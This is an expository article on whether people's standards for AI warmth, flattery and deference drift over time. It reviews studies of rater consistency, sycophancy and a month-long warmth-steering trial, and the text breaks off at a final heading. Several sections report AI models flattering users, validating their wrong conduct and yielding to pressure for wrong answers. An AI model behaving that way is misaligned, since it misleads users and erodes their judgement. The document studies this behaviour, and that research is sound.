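# Whether human standards for AI warmth, flattery and deference change over time

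## What a standard for AI personality is, and what would count as a change

An AI model's personality is how it addresses people: how friendly it is, how much it praises them, and how readily it gives way when they object. Developers shape much of this by asking people to rate replies. They use the ratings to train models toward the manner raters like, and also to test finished models. Both uses assume that a rating means the same thing in March as in October, which may be wrong. People may tire of a cheerful manner or come to expect it, or a company may hire different raters, and then an identical reply gets a different score.

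A standard is the point at which a person stops finding a behaviour acceptable. It differs from a single rating as a teacher's pass mark differs from the mark on one essay. A standard drifts when judgements of the same behaviour move in a consistent direction over time. Anyone looking for drift has to know what the ratings measure, but ratings of AI replies measure several things at once.

### How developers collect ratings and use them

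In the most common arrangement a rater sees a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. Raters may also rank several replies, score each on a scale or write critiques, but pairwise choices remain popular because they are simple and fit standard statistical models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each reply a number, r, and in the usual form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

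P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%. Once the scores fit the raters' choices, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding five points to every reply's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A rater who finds both replies grovelling but has to pick one therefore leaves the same record as a rater who finds both delightful. Pairwise choices can show that people have begun to rank replies differently, but not, on their own, that the cut-off for what is acceptable has moved. Scores on a fixed scale could show that, if "4 out of 5" has kept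 its meaning.

Pairwise choices are also used to test models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a check in which three people compared unlabelled replies to 150 prompts from one model before and after training, choosing Response A, Response B or a tie. Two of them favoured the same version, by 77 to 58 and by 82 to 51, while the third split 68 to 70. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common way to handle such differences is to give each annotator a parameter for how reliably their choices follow the reward model's scores. This suits a careless rater better than a careful one who dislikes praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference data are judgements made under particular instructions, cultural assumptions and time pressure, and that reasonable people may disagree on them.

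### Warmth, flattery and deference

Warmth is friendliness, care and personal interest in the user, expressed in a model's replies. Flattery is praise of the user beyond what the facts support. Deference is giving way to the user's view or wishes without good reason. Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement, validation or praise, and includes both flattery and deference.

Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and open a café on four months' savings, says that four months is surely enough, and asks for an opinion. A warm reply might be, "I can see how much this means to you, and I'd love it to work. Four months isn't enough, though, because rent and fittings will use up most of your savings before you open." A flattering reply might be, "You have a rare instinct for business. Four months isn't enough, though." A deferential reply might be, "Yes, four months should be enough." The warm reply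 is friendly without agreeing that the savings are enough. The flattering reply still includes the bad news, and the deferential reply contains no compliment and not much friendliness. Real replies usually mix warmth, flattery and deference, which is why people so easily mistake one for another.

Whether praise counts as flattery depends on who receives it and for what. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excess praise as the praise in a reply minus the praise the situation warrants, with a minimum of zero. The better the user's contribution is relative to what one would expect from that user, the more praise it warrants. Strong encouragement for a simple sum is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The researchers deliberately set no universal threshold, and in their own data people differed over which praise was excessive. Two of the researchers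 labelled 1,000 replies as containing warranted or excessive praise, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two schoolteachers with more than 30 years in the classroom, given little more than a definition of praise, agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at only 0.45 on average.

Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The reliability of the ratings was 0.96 out of 1 when averaged over all 106 experts, but only 0.18 for a single expert. By the standard formula, averaging three experts would give a reliability of about 0.40, so replacing the members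 of a small panel could easily change its verdict. However, the experts were rating only how sycophantic each behaviour is, and a person can call a reply sycophantic and still tolerate it.

Experiments often confound agreement with warmth, because an AI instructed to agree tends to adopt a friendlier tone too. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this by giving an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI identical instructions on tone and style, so that only the response to the user's views differed.

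### Liking a reply, wanting more of it, and accepting it

A rater can give a reply a high rating because they liked it, because they want more like it, or because they accept it, meaning they think a model ought to be allowed to answer this way. Someone may enjoy a compliment, not want another, and think that software shouldn't give compliments at all. Only acceptance bears directly on a standard, and most studies ask about liking or wanting.

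The best-known example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in *Science*. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

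Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher. They also rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher, both in the live chat and in the imagined disputes where the reply was presented as coming from an AI. But their agreement with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened" fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chat, while their conviction that they had been in the right rose by 62%, 43% and 25%, respectively. Quality ratings alone would have made the sycophantic replies look like a success.

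Neither the quality question nor the return question asked whether a model should answer like this. Participants may not have been in a position to say, since they called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one, and nobody can apply a standard against flattery that they haven't noticed. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but the experiments did not test this. They also had no neutral condition. Sycophantic replies beat replies that told people they were wrong, which is a weaker result than beating an even-handed reply. (The team found that readers tended to take "neutral" replies as mild approval.)

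How much people appear to prefer sycophancy depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in economic and social tasks, some after a chat with an ordinary model and some after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model already leaned towards the user, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial inclination, against 77% for the more sycophantic version. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and their enjoyment separately, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that took effect for some of them. The extra sycophancy lowered usefulness by 0.07 points, enjoyment by 0.03 points, and demand for the same chatbot by 1.5 percentage points, though the effect on demand was only marginally significant.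 These effects are tiny, but they run against the idea that people always want more sycophancy. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, they suggest that people prefer approval to rebuke but gain little from more approval than current models already give.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default model. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. In a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. Naveed and Fain also cite an international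 survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, so the standard people stated did not match the ratings participants gave. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so it is unclear whether participants rated the accuracy-first version lower because it disagreed with them or because it sounded cold.

A single score for sycophancy can hide such conflicts. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer to check against. They began with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier research, had 291 people apply them to conversations between a user and a chatbot, and cut the list to 16 and then, with another 291 people, to eight. A further 295 people confirmed the structure. The eight statements fall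 into three groups:

- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness, such as "excessive flattery" and eagerness to please.
- Excitement, meaning enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

Readers who saw more excitement in a chatbot trusted it more and were more inclined to use it (correlations of about 0.25 and 0.3), while those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less and were less inclined to use it (about −0.3 and −0.2). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust or intention to use. On the full scale these tendencies cancelled out, and the correlation with intention to use was −0.01 in both samples. If people came to welcome excitement more and resent obsequiousness more over a year, the overall correlation might not change. But Rehani and colleagues' participants were reading other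 people's conversations, and people who are being flattered themselves may notice it less.

Perceived warmth does not always rise with validation either. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About 500 people rated the replies to personal conflicts, and about 500 others rated the replies to workplace conflicts. Perceived sycophancy rose across the levels, especially sharply between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. Warmth was lowest for critical replies, peaked at the affirmative level and then declined in most conditions, though in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most effusive replies. The questionnaire defined warmth as being warm,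 friendly and sincere, which may explain part of the decline, since heavy flattery rarely looks sincere.

When warmth scores rise with validation and then fall, averages are hard to interpret. A reply can get the same middling score for too little validation or too much, so a developer who sees the score drop can't tell from the number alone whether to add validation or reduce it.

### A cut-off model of acceptance

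The experiments on liking and wanting did not bring people back months later to judge the same replies again. They show what a judgement of AI personality consists of, and they leave open whether it moves. A simple model helps to say what movement would look like. A rater accepts a reply when

f + e < c

where f is how flattering the reply seems to that rater, e is random error that averages zero, and c is the rater's cut-off, which is to say the standard. The same form works for deference. For warmth it would need a lower limit too, since people also mark replies down for being cold.

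Now suppose that the share of raters who accept a certain kind of reply goes up or down between spring and autumn. Five explanations are available:

- Noise: the error e comes out differently on each occasion, and the average wobbles in no consistent direction.
- Habituation: after repeated exposure the same praise makes less impression, so f falls while c stays where it was.
- Recalibration: the rater has recently seen a run of unusually flattering or unusually plain replies, and c moves to suit that range.
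- Composition change: no individual's f or c moves, but people with different cut-offs join or leave the group.
- Norm shift: c moves across a population because people have changed their minds about what a model ought to do, as they might have after OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Ratings can also change simply because the replies changed. Developers update their models, and this month's answer to a prompt may contain less praise than last month's. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people rate the same fixed set of replies, called anchor items, in every period.

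The explanations are hard to tell apart because acceptance depends only on the gap between c and f. Suppose a reply has a perceived flattery (f) of 5, the rater's cut-off (c) is 6, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The rater accepts the reply 84% of the time. Acceptance rises to 93% if habituation lowers the perceived flattery to 4.5, if the cut-off rises to 6.5, or if the developer has quietly toned the reply down by half a point. Anchor items rule out the toned-down reply. To separate habituation from a moving cut-off, an evaluator has to ask how flattering the reply is as well as whether it is acceptable, and must assume that people still use the flattery scale as they did before.

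A composition change can shift a group's average even if no rater's standard changes. Suppose half the raters have a cut-off of 6 and the other half a cut-off of 4, so that the lenient half accept the reply 84% of the time and the strict half 16%. The group average is 50%. If strict raters drop out until they make up a fifth of the group, the average rises to 70%. Detecting this requires a record of who gave each rating.

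Noise can also mislead, even though it has no consistent direction. With perceived flattery still at 5 and the cut-off still at 6, doubling the standard deviation of the error lowers acceptance from 84% to 69%. Tired or hurried raters would produce that drop, and on a chart it would look as if the public had become less tolerant of flattery.

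## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Of the five explanations, noise is the easiest to measure, because an evaluator only has to ask people the same question again. Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. If a rater judges 100 replies in March and gives the same judgement on 80 of them in April, their test-retest agreement is 80%.

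Developers more often measure whether raters agree with each other than whether each rater gives the same answer twice. Suppose Ana finds a gushing reply acceptable and Ben finds it grovelling, and both say the same a month later. Their standards are stable, even though they disagree with each other. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters may also agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. They distinguish reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, which is whether the result is correct. Test-retest agreement is evidence only of reliability.

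Even a rater with a fixed standard won't always agree with themselves, because of the random error in the cut-off model. If p is the chance that the rater accepts a particular reply, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the chance of the same verdict both times is

p² + (1 − p)²

A reply that the rater accepts 84% of the time gets the same verdict twice only 73% of the time. For a reply exactly at the cut-off, the figure is 50%, and for one three standard deviations below it, over 99%. Test-retest agreement depends heavily on how many replies in the set are near the cut-off. A rater can change a quarter of their answers even if their standard hasn't changed.

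### Retests on language tasks

Researchers who collect labels from people rarely check whether those people would give the same labels again. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. That is very few, even though many of the other papers had no need to report it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Where the time between ratings was clear, raters mostly labeled the items again in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answers.

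Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, on language tasks rather than AI personality. For each of four tasks, they chose 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed a lot. Thirty paid online workers in the United States began the study, and 16 completed all the tasks and repeated them two weeks later.

| Task | Possible labels | Same rater, two weeks apart | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
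| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters disagreed with each other about a third of the time and with their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore be noise in each rater's own answers. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from a few careless people. The items were unusually contentious, so these agreement rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary material. The tasks also aren't strictly comparable, because someone choosing at random would match their earlier answer half the time with two labels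 but only a third of the time with three.

An earlier retest gave nearly the same result. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label hate speech twice, over a similar interval, and each person's two labels matched 74.5% of the time on average. Earlier research suggests that offensive phrases feel weaker in a second language, so the researchers expected people to be less consistent when the language changed between English and German, but they found no such drop.

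Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why raters disagree by looking at both whether raters agree with each other and whether they agree with their own earlier answers. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective, and they hold different but steady views. If they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. High agreement of both kinds suggests a straightforward item. Raters should rarely agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers. If they do, it might mean systematic errors or a change in public values.

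If it worked, this scheme would help developers of AI personalities tell whether raters have different tastes in praise or just can't decide, but it failed its test. Two researchers read the items and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels had no significant relation to how consistent the raters had been. However, the two researchers barely agreed on the labels, scoring between 0.02 and 0.47, where 0 is chance. The scheme may be wrong, or the labels may have been too unreliable to test it. Either way, it is not yet a reliable way to tell whether an inconsistent verdict on a flattering reply reflects taste or confusion.

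People seem to be less consistent when the gap between their answers is longer. Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. This could mean that judgements change over time, or only that people forget their first answers and stop repeating them from memory.

Few studies retest people after several months. In Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two people rated how subjective 250 Estonian news and web texts were, from 0 to 100, and rated them again four months later. They recognised some of the texts but didn't remember their scores. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.58 for one person and 0.42 for the other. The two people's second ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher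 than either person's correlation with their own earlier ratings.

The two people may have agreed more in the second round because of how the researchers chose the texts, rather than because they were moving towards a shared standard. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the others. Some of those gaps must have come from chance errors in the first round, which fresh ratings would not repeat. Across the full set of 1,000 texts, the same two people's first ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so their second-round agreement looks mostly like a return to its usual level. The same selection would also have lowered each person's agreement with their own earlier ratings.

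### Close calls in moral judgement

Moral choices resemble standards for AI more closely than language labels do, because they too concern what ought to happen. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions included details such as the years of life each patient stood to gain and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The researchers analysed participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

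When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, though the figures in its tables are 5–10% for the first study and 12–14% for the second.

These higher percentages can't be compared directly with the 74% for language tasks, because Boerstler and colleagues counted how often a person made their own more common choice, which is always at least half the time. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). On controversial cases, then, the kidney judgements were not much steadier than the labels for offensive text.

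People changed their answers more often when the decision was close. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person gave to each patient. On the controversial pairs, the gap between the two priorities had a rank correlation of 0.54 with consistency. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since on one controversial pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain them either, since people were 99% consistent on one easy pair whose patients differed in all five details.

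The cut-off model predicts the same pattern for AI replies. People should be consistent about grovelling praise and open rudeness, but inconsistent about replies near their own limit. A developer deciding how much praise an AI should give most needs to know about those borderline replies.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, suggests that some of the change is more than noise. In this study, 404 people did the kidney task in three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, again mostly on the harder pairs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session and checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same prediction about new pairs of patients.

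The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random errors at a constant rate wouldn't produce this pattern, because sessions a day apart would then differ as much as sessions ten days apart. Memory can't easily explain it either, because most of the pairs in each session were new. Some participants seem to have come to rely on fewer details about the patients, while others changed in ways that looked random. Fatigue could explain part of the change if people answered later sessions more carelessly. Keswani and colleagues didn't find that everyone moved the same way, so individuals may have drifted without shifting the group's average.

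### Retests on AI replies

There appears to be no study in which the same people rated the same AI replies for warmth or flattery twice, months apart. The closest evidence covers ten people over three days and concerns general preference.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like it when a model uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two replies to a question they had previously put to ChatGPT. One came from a model that had notes about the participant's habits and recent life, and the other from the same model without the notes. Participants could rate either reply much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten people came back and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

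They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). When they had originally called one reply much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). This fits the finding that slight preferences are less stable, but the samples are small. If the strength of the first preference made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in six.

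The treatment of ties makes the figures harder to interpret. All 75 of the original judgements were preferences, and a repeat counted as consistent only if the person preferred the same reply again. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counts as a change, just as switching to the other reply does. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 changes were ties. Ties made up 18% of the study's main set of judgements. If people gave ties at the same rate the second time, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be ties, leaving only 10 or 11 outright reversals. Someone who gave ties at that rate and otherwise chose at random would match their first preference only about 41% of the time, so even the 58.6% for slight preferences is further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

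The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, where it predicted people's choices correctly 72.8% of the time. They describe this as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. The model may still have room to improve, because a prediction can be right more often than a person agrees with themselves. Both of the person's answers contain noise, and the prediction need not. In the earlier example, a rater who accepts a reply 84% of the time matches themselves 73% of the time, but always predicting "accept" would be right 84% of the time.

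The study is more relevant to warmth than its subject suggests, since showing personal interest is part of being warm. In one example, the model that had the notes recommended spreading some films over several evenings because the user usually relaxes by watching TV. However, the instructions asked people which reply they would prefer to receive, so their answers don't show whether they thought the model should bring up their habits at all.

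Ratings of AI replies look steadier when the repeat comes quickly and the question is easier. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, and showed each person three of the pairs again later in the same session. People gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases (67–79%), depending on the kind of similarity. That is about the same rate as in the two-week retests, but here no score moved by more than one point. The percentage of identical answers is the same whether a changed answer moves from 4 to 5 or from 1 to 5, so an evaluator using a scale should also report how far the answers moved.

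A longer retest on flattery could use the eight statements that Rehani and colleagues developed for judging sycophancy, although they didn't test them on the same people twice. Rehani and colleagues also had language models apply the scale, with results that resembled those of human raters. Models can score much more consistently than people. When Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 score their 1,000 texts three times, the correlation between runs was about 0.98. But consistent scores from a model can't show whether people's own standards have changed.

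### Whether raters have a settled view to repeat

A rater's answer may change through error or because their standard has changed. Some raters may also give different answers because they have no standard for what they are judging. Political scientists call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people asked the same question at different times gave nearly unrelated answers on several political issues, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

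Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people also express non-attitudes, answers with no real opinion behind them, when they rate AI replies. They distinguish these from preferences constructed on the spot, errors caused by the task and genuine preferences. If they are right, training on every rating as though it were a preference teaches a model things that nobody wants.

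Ghafouri and colleagues drew part of their evidence from PRISM, an existing collection of ratings in which some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

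The scores show that people can be very inconsistent, but classifying a case as a non-attitude depended partly on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified that way. That judgement is especially doubtful for AI personality. A greeting is almost entirely manner, and someone might well have a view on whether software should sound that cheerful, although it's hard to think of a view that would lead someone to give both a 10 and a 100.

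Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look the same to an observer. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 25 don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This difference between people could easily be mistaken for a change over time. If a developer began screening out inconsistent raters in June, the average score might jump that month even though no one had changed their mind.

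Screening of this kind is an established idea. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing raters some items twice and tying their pay to how often their answers match, on the theory that a committed rater will be consistent. This should catch people who click at random, but it may also penalize careful raters. Participants in the kidney study slowed down on the answers they later contradicted, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Paying for consistency would also reward people for remembering their first answer, which would hide the changes that a study of drift is meant to detect.

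Raters with no settled view have no standard that could drift. Their answers may still shift in the same direction, for instance if the wording of the question changes, so evaluators should keep the wording fixed. Offering a "no opinion" option would also help, because survey researchers have found that answers change a lot when people can say they don't know.

### Why self-agreement cannot show drift

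Suppose one rater judges 200 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, judges them all again six months later, and changes 52 answers. Their test-retest agreement is 148 out of 200, or 74%, about the same as in the two-week retests. Whether their standard has drifted depends on how many of the 52 answers changed from acceptable to unacceptable and how many changed the other way.

| | Changes balanced | Changes mostly one way |
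|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, then unacceptable | 26 | 36 |
| Unacceptable, then acceptable | 26 | 16 |
| Same answer both times | 148 | 148 |
| Test-retest agreement | 74% | 74% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 7.7 |

A rater who accepted 120 replies the first time accepts 120 again in the balanced case, but only 100 in the other. In the second case the rater has become stricter by ten percentage points, but test-retest agreement does not show this change.

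McNemar's test is a standard way to check for such an imbalance. It ignores the unchanged answers and compares the number of changes in one direction, b, with the number in the other, c:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

With 36 and 16 changes, this gives 400/52, or about 7.7. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as high as 7.7 less than 1% of the time. With 52 changes, the split has to reach 34 to 18 to pass 3.84, so this test would usually miss a drift of much less than eight percentage points. If the rater changed only 20 answers, a split of 15 to 5 would be enough, and the test could detect a drift of five points. Test-retest agreement therefore helps determine how small a drift an evaluator could detect, even though it can't show drift itself.

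The test assumes that the changes are independent. A rater who is irritable during the second session may mark down dozens of replies, which will look like drift. A third session would help, because the ratings should recover if the cause was a bad mood rather than a changed standard. With many raters, an evaluator can't just add up everyone's changes, since 30 changes from one person are weaker evidence than one change from each of 30 people.

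For pairwise choices, the evaluator has to count changes towards or away from the warmer reply, because a switch from "Response A" to "Response B" doesn't show by itself which reply was warmer. The memory study grouped its 24 changes by the strength of the first preference. Grouping them by whether people moved towards or away from the personalised reply could have provided a small test of this kind.

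The choice of which replies to repeat can also create a false trend. Suppose an evaluator repeats only the replies that a rater accepted the first time, and each reply has an 84% chance of acceptance each time it is rated. The rater will reject about 16% of them the second time, and none can go from rejected to accepted, so a rater whose standards haven't changed will seem to have become stricter. Anchor items avoid this if the evaluator chooses them before anyone has rated them.

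## Whether people tire of a warm model

To detect drift, an evaluator has to follow the same people and see which way their ratings move. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 2,000 people's responses to warm models over four weeks. Participants' enjoyment of the models faded slightly while their attachment grew. The trial concerns AI personality directly, but it mainly measured liking and wanting, so it provides less evidence about what people accept.

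### Habituation, fatigue and a changed standard

Habituation is a weaker response to something after repeated exposure to it. Someone who moves next to a railway line may soon stop noticing the trains. Researchers have described the effect since 1887. *Habituation to pain* quotes a 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which excludes responses that weaken only because the senses or muscles are tired.

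Suppose a model opens every conversation with "It's so good to hear from you!" and a user's ratings of it fall over a month. The greeting may have less effect on the user than it did at first, which would be habituation. The user may be bored with the exercise and would now rate any model lower. Or the user may find the greeting as warm as ever but have decided that software shouldn't talk like that, which would be a changed standard.

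*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists several typical features of habituation. The response declines and then levels off. It declines faster when exposure is more frequent, and it recovers at least partly after a break. It also tends to return when the stimulus changes, whereas a tired person responds weakly to everything. These features come from research on simple stimuli and rewards, so applying them to AI warmth is an extrapolation, but they suggest some tests.

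| Test | Habituation | Fatigue with the task | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how warm the reply is | Seems less warm | No particular change | Seems as warm as before |
| Show a reply that is warm in a new way | Pleases again | Still gets a poor rating | Still seems too much |
| Wait a few weeks and ask again | At least partly recovers | Recovers | Need not recover |

### Setting a model's warmth with a steering vector

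Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Rather than telling it in words how friendly to be, they altered its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activations at one layer of the model, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. A positive λ makes the model friendlier and a negative λ makes it more distant. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual.

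To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. In the trial, they set the vector's strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A separate group of 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

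Prompting the models to be friendly would have been simpler than steering them, but users can undo a prompt. When simulated users asked models to act more like a tool, models that had only been prompted to be friendly dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point, even at steering strengths beyond those used in the trial. Participants who disliked their model's manner therefore couldn't easily change it by asking.

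Relationship-seeking includes not only warmth but also humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of wanting a lasting bond. The model's average score on sycophancy tests also rose with relationship-seeking, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People who came to enjoy the friendlier models less may therefore have been tiring of the friendliness, the agreement or the models' stories about themselves. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is more useful for studying agreement alone.

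The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in the census. Each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of the five strengths, to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. After each of the 20 conversations, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

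### What happened to liking

The table compares the two warm versions (λ above zero) with the two cold ones (λ below zero).

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm models | Change in the lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points | Fell |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points | No clear change |
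| How well it seemed to understand them | 10.3 points | Fell |
| How sad they felt when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose |
| How far it was a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points | No clear change |

The fall from 11 points to 4 is a 62% reduction, but less than half of it comes from people tiring of warm models. Between the first conversation and the twentieth, engagement ratings of warm models fell by about 3.2 points (0.17 a session), while ratings of cold models rose by about 3.6 points (0.19 a session). A three-point drop on a 100-point scale is small for a month of daily use, and the rise for cold models needs explaining just as much.

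Fatigue with the task can't explain the narrowing by itself. Everyone had the same schedule and forms, so general boredom should have lowered the cold models' ratings too. Fatigue may have contributed to the decline in ratings of personal conversations, since people asked to discuss their personal lives every weekday for a month may run out of things they want advice about. These conversations began 2.6 points more engaging than policy ones, but lost 0.22 points a session relative to them and ended about 1.6 points behind. Their helpfulness ratings fell faster, by 0.28 points a session relative to policy conversations.

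Ratings peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They cite their calibration study as evidence that garbled replies didn't cause the drop. The preferred strength is a little above 0.3, roughly where they place typical models released in 2025.

The trial doesn't establish whether people also tire of moderate warmth most slowly. In its main statistical model, average liking can follow a curve as strength increases, but the rate at which liking changes over time can only follow a straight line as strength increases. This assumes that the trend at a strength of 1 differs from the unsteered model's trend by twice as much as the trend at 0.5 does. To find out which level of warmth lasts best, a developer would need to estimate a separate trend for each level.

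### What happened to wanting

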